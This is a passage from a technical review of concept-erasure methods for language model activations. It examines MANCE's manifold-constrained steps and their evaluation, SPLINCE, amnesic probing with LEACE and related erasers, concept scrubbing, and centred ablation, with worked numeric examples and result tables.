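MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, erases a concept by moving each activation in 60 small steps, using a nonlinear probe to choose the direction. It uses nearby natural activations, meaning unedited ones from ordinary inputs, to limit the direction and length of each step.

### The manifold constraint hypothesis

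A manifold is a surface, often curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. Avitan and colleagues suppose that natural activations lie close to a manifold. Their manifold constraint hypothesis is that, if two edits have the same effect on the target concept, an edit that follows the manifold preserves other concepts better than one that leaves it. If so, edit size is a poor guide to damage, because a long move along the manifold could do less harm than a short move off it.

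Research on steering gives the idea some support. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied tasks whose possible answers form a sequence or a cycle. For ages and letters, the activations and the model's output probabilities each lay on an open curve. Steering along the activation curve kept the outputs natural, while steering in a straight line made them less natural. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that different steering directions work better in different regions of activation space, which is a reason to choose the direction separately for each activation.

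An edit that leaves the surface may also do harm by switching on hidden pathways, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as units or directions that stay inactive for natural activations in a given context. The paper also describes harmless departures, so leaving the surface doesn't necessarily do damage.

Avitan and colleagues checked whether such a surface exists by estimating its number of dimensions with TwoNN, which compares each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The estimates were 34 to 53 for the sycophancy data and 365 to 461 for the biographies. The angle between a single direction for the whole concept and the directions that suited individual activations averaged 77° to 83° for sycophancy and 52° to 56° for gender. They read the large angles as a sign that one direction can't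 describe sycophancy well. But two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional activation space are almost always close to 90° apart, so noisy estimates of the individual directions could also produce large angles.

MANCE's largest gains came on gender, although these figures suggest that sycophancy should benefit most. Avitan and colleagues expect the constraint to help less as the surface's dimension approaches the number of coordinates, and the surface for gender has about ten times as many dimensions as the one for sycophancy, which makes the constraint much looser. In a model with 1,536 coordinates, a surface with 40 dimensions would keep on average 2.6% of the squared length of a random direction, while one with 400 would keep 26%. On sycophancy, however, LEACE and covariance matching already remove nearly everything the probe can find.

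### How MANCE takes a step

In each round, MANCE does the following for every activation x:

1. Find its k nearest neighbours among the natural activations. These always come from the unedited data, even after earlier rounds have moved x.
2. Find the perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … along which the neighbours vary most, and the spread σⱼ along each (a singular value). The number of directions kept is the TwoNN estimate, or eight if that is larger.
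3. Calculate the gradient of the probe's score at x and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
4. Keep only the part of u that lies along the local directions, weighting each direction by its spread. This gives d = Σⱼ σⱼ(vⱼᵀu)vⱼ, which MANCE scales to length 1 to get the step direction û.
5. Calculate ρ, the mean distance from x to its neighbours, and move x to

x − λ(ûᵀx)û, where λ = min(64, ερ / |ûᵀx|) and ε = 0.1.

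MANCE retrains the probe every eight rounds. Avitan and colleagues used the same settings in all their tests.

For example, suppose the activation (2, −2.65, 5) has four neighbours. Two are 4 away along the first coordinate, one on each side, and two are 2 away along the second, also one on each side. The mean distance ρ is 3, so the step can be at most 0.3 long. The neighbours don't vary along the third coordinate, and their spread along the first is twice their spread along the second.

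Suppose the scaled gradient u is (2/7, 3/7, 6/7). The projection removes the third coordinate, which is the largest. Weighting the first coordinate twice as heavily as the second then gives a direction proportional to (4, 3, 0), so û is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The activation (2, −2.65, 5) has a component of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 2.65 = 0.01 along û. The coefficient λ is therefore 0.3/0.01 = 30, and the activation moves by 0.3 to (1.76, −2.83, 5).

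To first order, this step lowers the probe's score by 49% as much as a step of the same length along the full gradient, so MANCE must move an activation further for the same immediate effect on the probe. The hypothesis is that this longer move does less damage to other concepts.

Weighting directions by their spread is meant to keep edited activations in the regions best covered by their neighbours. The evidence for this is mixed, since in a small steering experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva, high-variance directions were more harmful.

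### Why the step is not a projection

When λ is 1, the formula is a projection that removes the activation's whole component along û. Values of λ above 1 reverse the component's sign. In the example, a λ of 1 would have moved the activation by only 0.01, but a λ of 30 changed the component from 0.01 to −0.29, which is 29 times as large in magnitude.

Such overshooting was normal in the experiments. The average coefficient on text was 29.31, and in a typical setting about nine out of ten of them were above 14. Unless λ reaches its maximum of 64, the component in the formula cancels out and every step has length ερ, a fixed fraction of the distance to the activation's neighbours, regardless of how much of the concept lies along û.

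*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) scales its target for each activation by how closely the activation already aligns with the concept direction, so it leaves unrelated activations mostly unchanged. MANCE, by contrast, would move an activation with a component of 0.01 along that direction just as far as one with a component of 1 if both had the same local radius ρ.

A fixed-length step also needn't destroy information. Suppose four activations share the same û and ρ, have components of 0.05, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.05, and move by 0.3. Their new components are −0.25, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.25. These still differ, so a nonlinear probe could in principle learn to undo the step, whereas a true projection would set all four components to zero. In practice û and ρ vary between activations, so the step can merge some of them. The edit may also leave the concept in a form that a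 small probe has trouble learning, as Akbari and colleagues found with one version of their encoder.

The step also doesn't always lower the probe's score. It always moves the activation towards the point where its component along û is zero, so replacing u with −u in the formula changes nothing. The step lowers the score if the component starts positive and raises it if the component starts negative. If the second coordinate in the example were −2.70, the component would be −0.02, and the step would raise the score. Adding the same constant to every activation could therefore reverse some steps, even though it wouldn't change what a refitted probe can recover.

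If û and ρ stayed the same, the next step would return the activation in the example to where it started. This probably isn't what usually happens, because such a back-and-forth would make about half of the coefficients close to 1, and coefficients that low were rare. The direction presumably changes a lot from round to round.

### The tests on text and images

Avitan and colleagues tested three versions. MANCE uses the 60 rounds alone, MANCE+ applies LEACE before them, and MANCE++ applies LEACE and then covariance matching before them. The rounds are nonlinear, so they can turn differences in spread into differences between the class means. MANCE+ and MANCE++ therefore don't keep LEACE's guarantee against linear probes. Applying LEACE again at the end would restore the guarantee on the fitting data.

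There were 119 settings, 39 with text and 80 with photographs. In the text settings, the control concepts were profession for gender, the preferred answer for sycophancy, and helpfulness for safety. Each of the 40 facial attributes had two photograph settings, one with the least correlated controls and one with the most correlated. The photographs came from CelebA, a set of celebrity pictures, and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, turned each one into a 768-dimensional vector.

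The next table shows average leakage on text when the control concept could lose at most 1 or 3 points of accuracy. It also gives each method's coverage (out of 39) and the number of settings the method brought to chance. AmbCE++ is a version of MANCE++ without the manifold constraint.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Covered | At chance | Leakage, 3-point budget | Covered | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
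| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 5 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 9.6 | 30 | 12 | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 7 | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 4 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 13 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 | 20 | 7 | 9.8 | 30 | 11 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 13 | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 | 23 | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 19 | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

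MANCE++ was clearly ahead at the 3-point budget. At the 1-point budget, MANCE+ did better than MANCE++ on all three measures, so covariance matching seems to use too much of the budget when the limit is strict.

The difference between the two budgets was largest for gender, which correlates with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models at the 1-point budget and in 12 at the 5-point budget. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, gender leakage fell from 21.5 points at the 1-point budget to 0.8 at the 3-point budget.

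Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE on the output of earlier erasers. At the 1-point budget, average leakage fell from 15.2 to 1.8 points for INLP, from 11.5 to 1.6 for IGBP and from 19.1 to 1.5 for LEACE. The starting values differ slightly from those in the table above because the paper's two tables don't agree. The 60 rounds clearly make the concept much harder for the test probe to find, but these results don't show whether the local projection is responsible.

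### Results with correlated and uncorrelated controls

For images, the table gives average leakage with the number of attributes covered in brackets, out of 40.

| Method | Least correlated controls, 1 point | Least correlated controls, 3 points | Most correlated controls, 1 point | Most correlated controls, 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.6 (39) | 6.4 (40) | 3.9 (20) | 6.2 (37) |
| INLP | 5.5 (40) | 5.5 (40) | 5.8 (40) | 5.6 (40) |
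| IGBP | 5.8 (36) | 5.3 (40) | 7.0 (40) | 5.6 (40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (15) | 0.0 (29) | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (15) |
| MANCE++ | 0.7 (39) | 0.0 (40) | 0.5 (19) | 2.6 (34) |

With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ performed best, bringing 35 attributes to chance at the 1-point budget, compared with 26 for INLP and 15 for Obliviator.

The results differ for the most correlated controls. At the 1-point budget, leakage averages 0.5 points for MANCE++ over the 19 attributes it covered and 5.8 points for INLP over all 40. On those 19 attributes, INLP's per-attribute results average 0.9 points, and both methods brought 15 of them to chance. INLP also brought to chance 11 attributes that MANCE++ couldn't edit within the budget. At the 3-point budget, comparing only the 34 attributes that both methods covered reduces the gap from 3.0 points to 1.3, with MANCE++ at 2.6 and INLP at 3.9.

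Avitan and colleagues say that MANCE++ outperforms the baselines most where the target is hardest to remove without damaging the controls. On images, this holds for coverage against Obliviator (19 attributes to 2 at the 1-point budget), but not against INLP. MANCE++ completely erased the attribute "male" at the 1-point budget when the controls were attributes like blurriness and straight hair. When the controls were closely related attributes such as lipstick and makeup, it had no permitted edit at the 1-point budget and left 37.3 points of leakage at both the 3-point and 5-point budgets, the same as LEACE.

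The image results are also based on little data. The erasers had 1,200 training images for 768 coordinates, and the test set had only 300 images, so a single image changes the measured leakage by a third of a percentage point. Some attributes are too rare for accuracy to be informative. About 2% of the people in CelebA are bald, or around six images out of 300. A probe that always predicts "not bald" is right about 98% of the time, so even a good detector can beat it by only about two points. LEACE reached chance on 16 of the 40 attributes, which suggests that many of the image settings were easy.

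### Which Obliviator figures to believe

The paper gives two conflicting results for Obliviator on text. The per-setting results in the appendix support the one used above, which covers 39 settings. They list permitted Obliviator edits with gender leakage of 13.5 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 15.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 24.6 in Mistral-7B, and none of these could be part of the average of zero in the other table. That average covers 13 settings, the same number in which Obliviator reached chance, so it probably includes only the successes. Even 39 may be slightly too high, since the paper mentions two safety settings in which Obliviator exceeded the 1-point budget. Avitan and colleagues describe the zero as an artefact of how few settings Obliviator covers, but on text its weakness was leakage rather than coverage. The table with the zero average also shows that MANCE adds nothing to Obliviator, but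 this applies only to settings where there was nothing left to remove.

Obliviator may not have run long enough either, and a longer run might have left less leakage. It took 23.6 seconds in Avitan and colleagues' timing test on gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Akbari and colleagues' own tests on the biographies, it needed about 480 seconds to reach chance on BERT and about 430 on DeepSeek-7B. These times aren't directly comparable because the hardware and the amount of data differed.

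It would probably also have done more damage. Simai and colleagues compared Obliviator with their own method on DeepSeek's activations, at the level of erasure where probes predicted gender with about 57% accuracy. Probes then predicted profession with 50% to 70% accuracy after Obliviator and 76% after their own method. They published three months after Avitan and colleagues but didn't test MANCE, so there is no direct comparison between the two newest nonlinear erasers.

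### Why the unconstrained variant is a poor test

AmbCE++ was meant to test the hypothesis. It uses the same preprocessing and kind of probe as MANCE++, but follows the full gradient with a fixed coefficient of 29.31. Its leakage on text was 5.7 to 10.0 points depending on the budget, compared with 0.0 to 1.6 for MANCE++. Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the manifold constraint.

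But using the same average coefficient doesn't make the distances moved the same. With the coefficient fixed at 29.31, each step multiplies the component by −28.31, and two steps in the same direction would multiply it by about 800.

The activations would grow even if every round used an unrelated random direction. If u has length 1, the squared norm after a step is

‖x‖² + λ(λ − 2)(uᵀx)².

For a random direction in d dimensions, (uᵀx)² averages ‖x‖²/d, so a coefficient of 29.31 multiplies the squared norm by about 1 + 800/d. The norm would grow by about 38% per round in the narrowest model (896 coordinates) and about 7% in the widest (5,376). Over 60 rounds, even the smaller rate compounds to a 64-fold increase.

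If 29.31 is instead the length of each AmbCE++ step, the comparison is no better. In an 896-coordinate model whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, a single step would be about as long as a typical activation. According to an appendix to the paper, MANCE uses a local cap because a fixed step size means different things in different models. That is also a reason not to use one fixed coefficient for the comparison.

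AmbCE++ appears to have taken steps that were too long. LEACE and covariance matching alone met the 1-point budget in 30 text settings, but AmbCE++, which starts from their output, met it in only 20. So in at least ten settings, even its first step must have broken a budget that the preprocessing had met. A short enough step in any direction would have barely changed the control accuracy.

AmbCE++ did much better on images. With the least correlated controls and a 5-point budget, it covered all 40 attributes with an average leakage of 0.7 points, compared with 5.1 for the preprocessing alone and 0.0 for MANCE++. On images, following a nonlinear probe was enough to remove most of the leakage left after preprocessing, even without a manifold constraint and with badly chosen step lengths.

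### Choosing among 60 steps on the test data

Sampling error can't explain the main result on text, even though choosing the reported step on the test rows gave MANCE 60 chances at a good score and LEACE only one. The standard error is about one point, and LEACE, INLP and IGBP leaked 9 to 19 points more than MANCE++ at the 3-point budget. MANCE++'s advantage over Obliviator was 4 points, which is also more than sampling error would produce on average over so many settings.

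Failures in training the probes are a greater concern. In most text settings, the reported accuracy after MANCE++ equals the chance floor to three decimal places. A probe usually scores exactly the floor because it gives every input the same answer, which may happen because the concept is gone or because the probe's training failed. Failed training is plausible here because the probe for gender in Gemma-3-12B after LEACE scored exactly the floor but missed information that was still present. With a new probe for each of 60 steps, a single failure could be enough to produce a report of zero leakage.

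The control probes look unreliable too. For the same model, LEACE appeared to raise profession accuracy by 3.5 points. Adding covariance matching lowered it to 8.7 points below the original. MANCE++ edits that output further, yet accuracy after it was only 1.0 point below the original. An edit can't restore information that an earlier one destroyed, so at least one of these probes must have learned poorly. Swings this large make it hard to tell whether a method met a 1-point budget in a single setting.

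MANCE++ had 60 chances to record a high control accuracy, which may also explain why it sometimes met a budget that its own preprocessing had exceeded. With the most correlated image controls and a 1-point budget, LEACE and covariance matching covered 12 attributes and MANCE++ covered 19. Those repeated chances would produce this pattern even if the later steps did nothing to protect control accuracy.

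Choosing the step on the validation rows doesn't rule out the failure of a single probe, so the final test also needs several new probes for the target concept and for each control.

### Running time

Avitan and colleagues timed each method on gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using one Nvidia B200 graphics processor.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| LEACE | 3.7 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 7.3 |
| AmbCE++ | 19.8 |
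| IGBP | 20.3 |
| Obliviator | 23.6 |
| INLP | 286.9 |
| MANCE | 458.8 |
| MANCE+ | 470.5 |
| MANCE++ | 474.9 |

Finding the local directions took about half of MANCE's running time, and moving data between processors and calculating outside the graphics processor took another 40%. Avitan and colleagues expect better code to make it several times faster. Eight minutes is short for a single experiment, but MANCE also needs more computation than LEACE for every new input. LEACE applies one fixed formula, while MANCE has to keep the natural activations, search them for neighbours and recalculate the local directions in every round.

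### Separating direction from distance

A fair test of the hypothesis would run MANCE++ with and without the local projection, changing nothing else. Both versions would start from the same preprocessed activations and retrain their probes on the same schedule. In each round, both would move an activation by a tenth of the same local radius, one along û and the other along the full gradient u. Both would use the gradient's sign to make sure the probe's score goes down.

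Equal steps don't guarantee equal total distances, because one version may change direction more often. After each round, the experimenter should therefore measure how far each activation is from its starting point and shorten the total move in the version that went further until the distances match. Aparin and Gaintseva used a similar design for steering, bringing different methods to the same angle before testing whether preserving the norm mattered.

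At the same total distance, the full gradient may remove more of the concept, since it lowers the probe's score faster. Comparing control damage only at equal distance could then favour the local projection just because it erased less. Plotting leakage and control damage at many distances would let the experimenter compare damage at equal leakage as well. If the local projection still does less damage, the direction matters. If the two versions do equally well, MANCE's advantage over AmbCE++ came from controlling the length of its steps.

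A third version could project the gradient onto the same number of randomly chosen directions, with the same weights and step length. If it preserved the controls as well as MANCE++ did, the benefit would come from restricting the edit to fewer directions rather than from following the surface where natural activations lie.

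## What the edit does to other information and to the model's output

The smallest edit that erases a concept can do more harm than a larger one. A fixed classifier, or the rest of the network, responds to particular directions in the activations, and a larger edit sometimes keeps the signal along those directions closer to its original strength.

### Protecting a task with a larger edit

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed an eraser called SPLINCE with this in mind. The user supplies the concept Z and a second label Y for the task to protect, such as profession. SPLINCE then applies a matrix P that meets two conditions:

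- P Cov(x, Z) = 0, which removes all linear information about the concept, as LEACE does.
- P Cov(x, Y) = Cov(x, Y), which keeps every coordinate's covariance with the task at its original value.

Many matrices meet both conditions, and SPLINCE uses the one with the smallest mean squared edit. No matrix meets both if activations covary with the task and with the concept along exactly the same direction, because P would have to both delete and keep that direction.

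For a binary concept, SPLINCE moves every activation along the mean gap δ, just as LEACE does, so the edit again has the form x − sδ. LEACE uses the s that varies least. SPLINCE uses the least variable s that is also uncorrelated with the task, which makes the mean squared edit

C / (1 − ρ²).

Here C is the size of the LEACE edit, and ρ is the correlation between the best linear predictions of the concept and the task from the activation. The edit is 56% larger than LEACE's when ρ is 0.6 and more than five times as large when ρ is 0.9.

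In a small example of what the extra movement achieves, half the people are surgeons (Y = 1) and half are nurses (Y = −1). Men (Z = 1) make up 80% of the surgeons, and women (Z = −1) make up 80% of the nurses. Each person's activation is (Y, Z).

| Eraser | Edited activation | Mean squared edit | Average first coordinate for surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (Y, Z) | 0 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | (Y − 0.6Z) × (1, 0) | 1.36 | 0.64 |
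| Orthogonal projection | (Y − 0.6Z) × (0.74, −0.44) | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| SPLINCE | (Y − 0.6Z) × (1.56, 0.94) | 2.13 | 1.00 |

All three erasers keep only Y − 0.6Z, the part of profession that gender does not predict. They differ in how large they make it and which coordinates they put it in.

Suppose a later component of the network detects surgeons by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.5. After LEACE, that coordinate is 0.4 for male surgeons and 1.6 for female surgeons, so the component misses all the men. After SPLINCE, the values are 0.63 and 2.5, so it detects both groups. SPLINCE makes the larger edit but does less harm here, although a component with its threshold at zero would work equally well after any of the three edits.

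SPLINCE can also do harm that LEACE avoids. It preserves the second coordinate's covariance with profession too, and that coordinate originally encoded gender. After the edit, the coordinate is positive for every surgeon and negative for every nurse. A frozen gender classifier that uses its sign would label all surgeons as men and all nurses as women, and be right 80% of the time. After LEACE, the same classifier would receive only zeros. Someone who wants to stop a fixed network from acting on gender should therefore check the frozen gender classifier as well as the task.

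Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE did better than earlier erasers on the biographies and on WinoBias, a test of whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. One baseline, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), is an orthogonal projection that deletes the directions in which activations covary with the concept. SPLINCE keeps all of the activations' covariance with the task by design. When the task and concept had a correlation of 0.9, LEACE kept 7% of that covariance and SAL kept 0.1%.

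### Projections that delete the same directions

Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same null space (they send the same vectors to zero), a linear probe refit without restrictions has the same information after either one.

The proof is short. Let P and Q be the two projections, and measure activations from their mean. Applying P twice is the same as applying it once, so P sends the difference x − Px to zero. Q has the same null space, so it sends that difference to zero as well, which gives

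Qx = QPx.

Anyone who has only the output of P can therefore apply Q to it and get exactly the output of Q. The reverse also works, because Px = PQx. A probe with weights w on the output of Q computes wᵀQx, which equals (Qᵀw)ᵀPx, so a probe with weights Qᵀw on the output of P gives each input the same score as the probe on the output of Q.

For a binary concept, LEACE, SPLINCE, the orthogonal projection along δ and full-rank SAL all have the same null space when fitted to the same data. INLP usually has a different one.

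A penalty on large probe weights favours SPLINCE over LEACE. In the example with surgeons and nurses, SPLINCE represents Y − 0.6Z at 1.82 times the length that LEACE does. A probe therefore needs only 55% as much weight to produce the same scores, so the penalty distorts it less. In this example, the advantage would vanish if the researcher rescaled each set of edited activations to the same total variance before training. With more coordinates, rescaling everything by one factor would not remove the advantage entirely, because SPLINCE also strengthens the task signal relative to the other directions. Researchers who compare edits using penalised probes should report how they scaled the probes' inputs.

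Refitting the classifier also helps to split a measured loss into two parts. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for the biographies, profession accuracy fell by 2.0 points, and refitting recovered 0.8 of them. Those 0.8 points were lost because the original classifier had been fitted to unedited activations. The other 1.2 points are a rough estimate of how much accuracy a linear classifier loses to the erasure itself. For a classifier not restricted to linear functions, another projection with the same null space could not have reduced the loss from erasure.

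### Part of speech in BERT

Amnesic probing measures how an edit affects the rest of the network. Because the rest of the network is frozen, the result depends heavily on the form of the edit. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, while LEACE removed 17, but the experiment did not show how much the choice of eraser changes the conclusion about what BERT uses.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the procedure with three erasers and three grammatical properties. The properties were a word's syntactic relation to the rest of the sentence (41 classes), a fine-grained part of speech (45) and a coarse one (12). Their procedure has four steps:

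1. Check that a linear probe can read the property from the activations, and that a refitted probe can't do so after the edit.
2. Measure how far the edit lowers the model's accuracy at predicting words.
3. Delete the same number of random directions and check that this does less damage.
4. Add the correct labels back to the edited activations and check that accuracy recovers.

The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit. Accuracy was this high because the words to be predicted were visible in BERT's input.

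| Edit | Syntactic relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random directions, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random directions, as many as Mean Projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random directions, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

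In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' reproduction of the original amnesic probing study, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so the INLP results give no evidence that BERT uses either one. This is probably because INLP had deleted almost everything, and so had a random control of the same size. INLP made 779 projections for the syntactic relation and 765 for the fine part of speech, while the standard BERT has only 768 coordinates. In the original study, the INLP result for the fine part of speech had passed this control, with 12.3% accuracy against 56.5% for random directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed more projections and attribute the difference partly to randomness in INLP.

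Mean Projection and LEACE passed the control for every property, but the control is a lenient test for them. It deletes the same number of random directions, which changes the activations much less than either method does. Deleting 12 random directions out of 768 removes on average 1.6% of an activation's squared length, and deleting 45 removes 5.9%.

Mean Projection and LEACE both delete the directions that separate the class means, so they leave a refitted linear probe with the same information. In step 1, probe accuracy on the syntactic relation was 14.33% after either edit, and on the other two properties the erasers were within two points of each other. Yet removing the syntactic relation lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 14.6 points with Mean Projection and 7.3 with LEACE. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered it by 7.3 and 3.9 points. BERT's reliance on these two properties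 would therefore look about twice as large to a researcher who used only Mean Projection as to one who used only LEACE.

LEACE makes the smaller edit, and in this case it also did less harm. That harm is still only an upper estimate of how much BERT relies on the property, because even the smallest edit can push the later layers outside their normal range. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying Mean Projection first because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the controls show it is needed. The gap between the two methods suggests running LEACE whatever the controls show, where the data allows.

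Adding the correct labels back, in step 4, raised accuracy to about 97% after Mean Projection or LEACE for all three properties. After INLP, accuracy reached only 87.1% for the syntactic relation and 92.2% for the fine part of speech, which supports the view that INLP had also destroyed other information. This test also has a weakness, because adding the labels required a change to the network that cut accuracy after LEACE on the coarse part of speech from 90.2% to 1.2%. Most of the restored accuracies are above the unedited model's 94.1%, so the labels or the new setup must have supplied more than the erasure removed.

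The edits mostly reduced accuracy on function words. When LEACE erased the coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21%, while accuracy on verbs did not change. INLP also lowered accuracy on verbs by 10 points and on nouns by 16. These breakdowns may rest on few words, since the 88% for determiners matches 15 correct answers out of 17.

### Erasing part of speech at every layer

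After an edit at one layer, later layers may compute the concept again. Concept scrubbing avoids this by erasing the concept from the input to every layer. Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing on seven language models from Meta's LLaMA family and EleutherAI's Pythia family, using part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger.

The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. For the control, they deleted random directions, as many as erasing the concept required, and drew new ones for every batch of text. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring context.

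| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

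Erasing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its loss by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL. Belrose and colleagues take the large rise after LEACE as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and they attribute the larger rise after SAL to damage to other features. If they had used only SAL and counted the whole rise as the effect of erasing part of speech, their estimate of the model's reliance on it would have been about two and a half times as high.

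The last column suggests that LEACE also overstates how much the models rely on the erased concept, at least for Pythia. A predictor that ignores context and uses only plain frequencies can reach a loss of 2.66 bits, but Pythia 6.9B's loss was 3.57 bits after LEACE. At least 0.91 bits of that loss can't come from missing information, so the edit must also have made the later layers predict worse than frequencies alone would. The same happened to two other Pythia models after LEACE and to all seven models after SAL.

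SAL differs from LEACE in two ways, and the experiment doesn't separate them. SAL ignores correlations between coordinates, so it makes a larger edit than necessary. It also projects towards the origin instead of the mean, which shifts every activation by the same vector whenever the mean has a component along the deleted directions. Refitting a probe would cancel that shift, but the network is frozen and can't adjust to it. Running SAL with the mean held in place would show how much of the extra loss comes from the shift.

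The order of fitting matters when an eraser acts at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so an eraser fitted on an unedited run may delete the wrong direction. Suppose the gap between the class means at layer 2 is (3, 4) in an unedited run, but becomes (0, 4) once layer 1 has an eraser. An orthogonal projection that deletes the direction (3, 4) then leaves a gap of (−1.92, 1.44). This gap is 2.4 long, 60% of its length before the projection, and a linear probe can still use it.

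The gap between the class means can also reappear after a complete linear erasure. LEACE leaves differences in spread between the classes, and a nonlinear layer can turn these into differences between the means. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser to the first layer's input, edits those activations, runs the layer on the result, and only then fits the next layer's eraser to the output.

Belrose and colleagues needed up to 500 gigabytes to store each layer's activations. Recomputing the activations from the start for every layer avoids the storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. Belrose and colleagues also want scrubbing tested on concepts much narrower than part of speech, which affects almost every word a model predicts.

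### Directions that overlap the average activation

An uncentred edit can go wrong even when it deletes a single direction. Work on steering usually uses directional ablation, which scales the mean gap to a unit vector u and replaces each activation x with x − λ(uᵀx)u, where the strength λ is normally 1. This measures the component along u from the origin, but activations at a network's last layer cluster around a shared average far from the origin. Dang and Ngo (2026) show in *Centered Ablation* what happens when u overlaps that average.

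Suppose the concept is an angry tone, which the second coordinate encodes. If neutral texts have an average activation of (10, 0) and angry texts have an average of (7, 4), the mean gap is (−3, 4), and the unit vector along it, u, is (−0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | Neutral text moves to | Angry text moves to | Remaining mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (6.4, 4.8) | (6.4, 4.8) | 0 |
| Ablation with an offset | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 |
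| Centred ablation | (10, 0) | (7, 0) | 3 |

Directional ablation completely erases the gap between the means of the angry and neutral text, so an ordinary linear probe would no longer distinguish them. But the ablation moves the neutral text by 6 and the angry text by only 1. Both end up with a second coordinate of 4.8, slightly more than the angry text had at the start. If the output layer produces angry words when that coordinate is high, the model will still produce them for the angry text and will now produce them for the neutral text too.

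Dang and Ngo derive the effect on the output exactly for edits after the last layer. There the model rescales the activation to a standard length and multiplies it by a fixed matrix G to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

ℓ(x) = √d Gx / ‖x‖.

After the edit, the scores are a positive multiple of

ℓ(x) − λ√d κ f, where κ = uᵀx / ‖x‖ and f = Gu.

The vector f is the same for every input and determines which tokens the edit favours or suppresses. The number κ, the cosine between the activation and u, determines how strongly the edit does this. If u overlaps the average activation, κ is far from zero on ordinary text, so the edit also affects text unrelated to the concept. If the overlap takes up much of u, the edit does too little, because less of u's fixed length points along what distinguishes the concept. Raising λ doesn't fix this, since it strengthens the effect on ordinary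 text in the same proportion.

The output collapses when the added term outweighs the differences between the model's own scores. The same few tokens then win at every position, and the model repeats itself. Dang and Ngo measure this with

β = λ√d |κ| σ_f / σ_ℓ,

where σ_f and σ_ℓ are the standard deviations of f and of the model's scores across the vocabulary. They tested 144 combinations of model, direction and calibration sample. Six had an average β above 1 on the texts the edit targeted, and about half their outputs were degenerate. In the other 138, β was at most 0.90 and the average rate was 0.6%. All six came from directional ablation on Gemma-2-9B, so a threshold of exactly 1 rests on one model.

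Their remedy, centred ablation, removes the overlap from the direction before using it. If m is the average direction of neutral activations, with each activation first rescaled to the same length, the new direction is

u − (uᵀm)m,

scaled to length 1. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the collapse rate from 50% to 1%.

An older remedy keeps u and subtracts an offset so that the average neutral activation does not move. Its effect on individual texts differs from that of centred ablation. In the example, the offset method moves a neutral activation of (12, 0) to (11.28, 0.96), which adds some anger, while centred ablation leaves it in place. On the three models with the largest overlaps, the share of answers to ordinary prompts that changed substantially was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the offset method than with centred ablation.

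Centred ablation leaves the part of the mean gap that lies along the average activation, 3 of the original 5 in the example, and a refitted linear probe can use the remainder to find the concept. The method suits someone who wants to change a fixed model's output while disturbing little else, but to stop new probes from finding the concept, the edit has to delete the whole gap, as LEACE or the offset method does.

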